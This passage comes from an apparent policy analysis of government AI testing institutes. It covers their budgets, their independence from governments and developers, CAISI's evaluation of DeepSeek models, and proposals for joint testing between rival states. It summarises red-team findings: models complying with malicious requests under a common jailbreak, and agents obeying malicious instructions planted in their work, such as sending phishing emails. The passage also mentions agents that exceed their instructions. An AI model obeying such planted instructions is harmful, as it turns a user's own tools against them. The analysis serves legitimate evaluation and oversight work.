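| Reserve | 15% | $1.03 million |
| **Total** | | **$7.92 million** |

The marking hours are scaled up from the earlier example of five models and 600 prompts per language. The $85 is AISI's figure for a full run with Opus, so it is too high for most open-weight models.

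The total of about $8 million is a tenth of AISI's yearly budget. That is about $320,000 per employee, compared with roughly $400,000 at AISI, which also gives research grants. If CAISI has 60 staff, its budget is only about $180,000 per employee, which suggests that it relies heavily on other agencies' people and equipment.

The pay estimate is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Doubling the pay of the institute's 16 technical staff would raise the total to about $11 million. Computing could also cost more. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Using ten times as many tokens in each long run would add about $1.8 million, including the reserve.

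Split equally among ASEAN's 11 members, the $8 million would come to about $727,000 each, which richer members such as Singapore could easily afford but Laos or Timor-Leste might refuse to pay. By comparison, ASEAN's entire secretariat ran on roughly $20 million a year in the late 2010s. If Singapore or Japan paid more, the other members could pay less, but they might then suspect that the biggest payer was choosing the tests.

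A UN-linked body that only wrote standards could do without the processors and most of the engineers, but it would have to spend more on participation. Bringing 60 experts from poorer countries to three meetings a year, at $5,000 a trip, would cost $900,000, not including pay for their time.

### Independence from governments

The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* transfers responsibility for AISI, a research organisation within government, from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, although AISI's website still placed it within DSIT at the end of November. The Cabinet Office is also taking charge of AI strategy and of getting the civil service to use more AI. The move should give AISI's warnings a quicker route to the prime minister, but it also means that the department responsible for AISI's testing will be promoting AI.

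AISI's staff have close links to the rest of the state. According to a copy of the Wikipedia article *AI Security Institute*, the institute's interim director in early 2026 was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. These links would probably reassure a British minister but not a Chinese developer.

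CAISI's position is less secure. According to two unnamed former officials cited by ABC News, the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

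A testing body that can lose its director within a week isn't well placed to publish findings the government dislikes. CAISI's director was dismissed within days of being hired in April 2026, the replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

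A law could give CAISI some protection. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If it passed, a later administration could not abolish the centre by order. But unless the bill also protected the director from dismissal and required the centre to publish, it would do little to shield the centre from political pressure.

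Another problem is that, under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both sets the classified threshold and judges whether it has been met. The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside checks that would leave the final decision with cleared agencies. It accepts that the checks would take extra time and money, but considers both manageable because the centres that would do them already work for the Defense Department.

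That would make mistakes less likely and keep developers' money out of the process. It would not satisfy a foreign government, because the Defense Department sponsors the centres and also includes the NSA. The NSA can reasonably reply that it is deciding when American agencies should look at a model, and that publishing the threshold would help attackers. Those are good reasons for a national procedure, but another country would have to trust its results without being able to check them.

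### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first large comparison of Chinese and American models on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three models from DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. These included public benchmarks and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

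The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. For its security tests, CAISI used DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work, such as orders to send phishing emails.

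CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His remarks made the evaluation easy to dismiss as advertising. Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models, called the evaluation a political attack disguised as science and objected that it contained no evidence of spyware or back doors. Critics can also cite CAISI's purpose, since NIST's budget request says the extra money would help secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

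Some of the findings do lean towards the American side. The announcement says DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the evidence is a single American model that cost 35% less on average for similar performance. In AISI's later hacking tests, by contrast, DeepSeek V4-Pro was far cheaper to run than Opus. A neutral body that wanted to measure propaganda would use disputed claims from several governments, including the US government.

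The core measurements are harder to dismiss. DeepSeek publishes its parameters, so anyone can repeat the public benchmarks and try the jailbreaks. The hijacking result matters to any company that lets a model read its email, whatever CAISI's motives were. Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks serves American interests, and a government that wants a policy between those two needs tests.

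CAISI has also reported Chinese progress. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called the model the most capable from any Chinese developer at its release in November 2025, and described growing depth in the Chinese industry. Five months later CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model.

The V4 results allow a rough check for bias in a private test. NIST reports that on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 78% and 44%, so the gap grew from 7 points to 34. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41% on the two tests, almost the same as DeepSeek, so PortBench seems to be hard on weaker models in general, wherever they come from. The gap may also have grown because models had seen some of the public questions in training. Without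 the GPT-5.4 mini scores, a Chinese reader might well suspect that CAISI had written the test to make DeepSeek look bad.

CAISI put the same DeepSeek model about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. This roughly matches AISI's separate estimates, although AISI tested only hacking and CAISI's figure covers five subjects, including mathematics. But the two governments are close allies, so their similar results may not persuade Beijing.

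The strongest criticism of CAISI is that it publishes so little about American models. Even if every number it published were correct, readers would still get a distorted picture of which country's models have serious faults.

### Independence from developers

The British government presents AISI's voluntary access to models as a success. In a June 2026 debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said that developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access". But AISI might soften a finding to keep that respect.

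AISI's record is mostly reassuring. In 2026 it published several unflattering findings about OpenAI's models, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a month after AISI's security incident, but there is no evidence that it did so to punish AISI for publishing anything. The record is inconclusive, though, because readers can't see any findings that AISI may have chosen not to publish.

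People also move between the institutes and the companies. Leung and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, both used to work at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. That October, Rishi Sunak, who had founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, though he said he would give the money to charity.

The institutes have good reason to hire from developers, because few other people have trained or attacked a frontier model. Both countries have rules against conflicts of interest, but these deal better with shares and lobbying than with a tester who hopes to work for OpenAI in two years. American law bars officials from handling matters in which they have a financial stake. Britain can make senior officials wait before they take a related job, or forbid them to lobby their old colleagues.

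Some of the ties are between organisations. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind under a new research agreement. This gives its researchers a closer view of how the company works, but also makes them collaborators with people whose models they test. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, is to receive up to £200 million ($268 million) in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is more than three years of AISI's basic budget, and the two companies are among those AISI tests most often.

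A regional institute could afford to refuse such gifts. In the budget above, long agent tests cost $170,000, about 2% of the total, even at full commercial prices. The institute would still need developers' help to test models without their safeguards, but it could publish its access agreements, including whether a developer may see, delay or edit a finding. It could also publicly list the models it was refused access to.

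Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British AI testing industry, and argue that if Inspect became the standard tool, British firms would have "a distinct advantage". They also think AISI could be an honest broker between the United States and China, since neither country created it. These two roles would be awkward to combine, because AISI would have to show that it chose its methods for technical reasons and not for Britain's commercial benefit.

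### What rival governments might accept

China and Western countries already cooperate on the science of AI safety. AISI provided the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated advisers. A few months later in Singapore, researchers from Tsinghua University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped draw up a shared list of safety research priorities. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI keeps Britain in touch with both the United States and China, but describes its path as delicate.

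DeepSeek has also let outsiders examine its work. It published a paper on its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, less than two weeks before CAISI's evaluation came out. Independent reviewers had asked for more detail on its methods and safety and could question DeepSeek's account, but their job was not to run a full set of government tests.

These cases involved reviewing research and agreeing on priorities. There appears to be no public example of Chinese and Western government testers examining a frontier model together.

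The easiest first step would be a blind comparison like the one the Network could run among its members. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could each test one American and one Chinese open-weight model and send their scores to a third party, perhaps Singapore. Including a model from each country matters because the testing will not last long if it only embarrasses one side.

The two laboratories would need to decide beforehand what counts as agreement. Suppose each gave a model 200 independent tasks of similar difficulty, and they scored it at 44% and 40%. The 95% margin on the difference is about 10 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. A gap of 20 points would mean someone had used different settings, made a mistake or cheated, and checking the logs should help establish which.

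The methods could be public, but some of the questions would have to stay secret. Each side could write half of these and let the other inspect them after the test. The questions could not be reused, which is a real drawback, but each side could then check a suspicion like the one about PortBench.

Mixed teams would do more to build trust. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites with their own instruments, when neither government trusted the other's figures. They were there to settle how to measure an explosion, which didn't require them to become friends or share bomb designs. A Chinese engineer could similarly watch a test in Singapore, check the settings and take home a copy of the logs. If the test used an open-weight model, nobody would have to reveal a company's secrets.

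Both governments would worry about what the visitors learned. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. CAISI works with the NSA, and AISI works with GCHQ's cybersecurity arm. A new way to jailbreak a widely used model is also a way to attack the people who use it. The testers could agree to tell the developer first and wait a fixed time before publishing, as security researchers often do with software flaws. That works poorly for open-weight models because the developer can't recall them.

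Technology could reduce the trust required. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data without the owner handing it over. With similar tools, a tester might run secret questions on a secret model, and each side would see only the final score. The two governments would still have to trust the hardware, and American companies design most of the suitable chips.

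Rival states could share test results on fraud, invented facts, agents that exceed their instructions and how well safeguards work in different languages long before they shared anything on weapons. A Southeast Asian institute would be a sensible host for those tests, since its members use both American and Chinese models. For hacking and biology, Washington and Beijing will probably accept no more than a common test procedure for now. Each would follow it at home and share a short statement of the result, without details of how the model completed the task.
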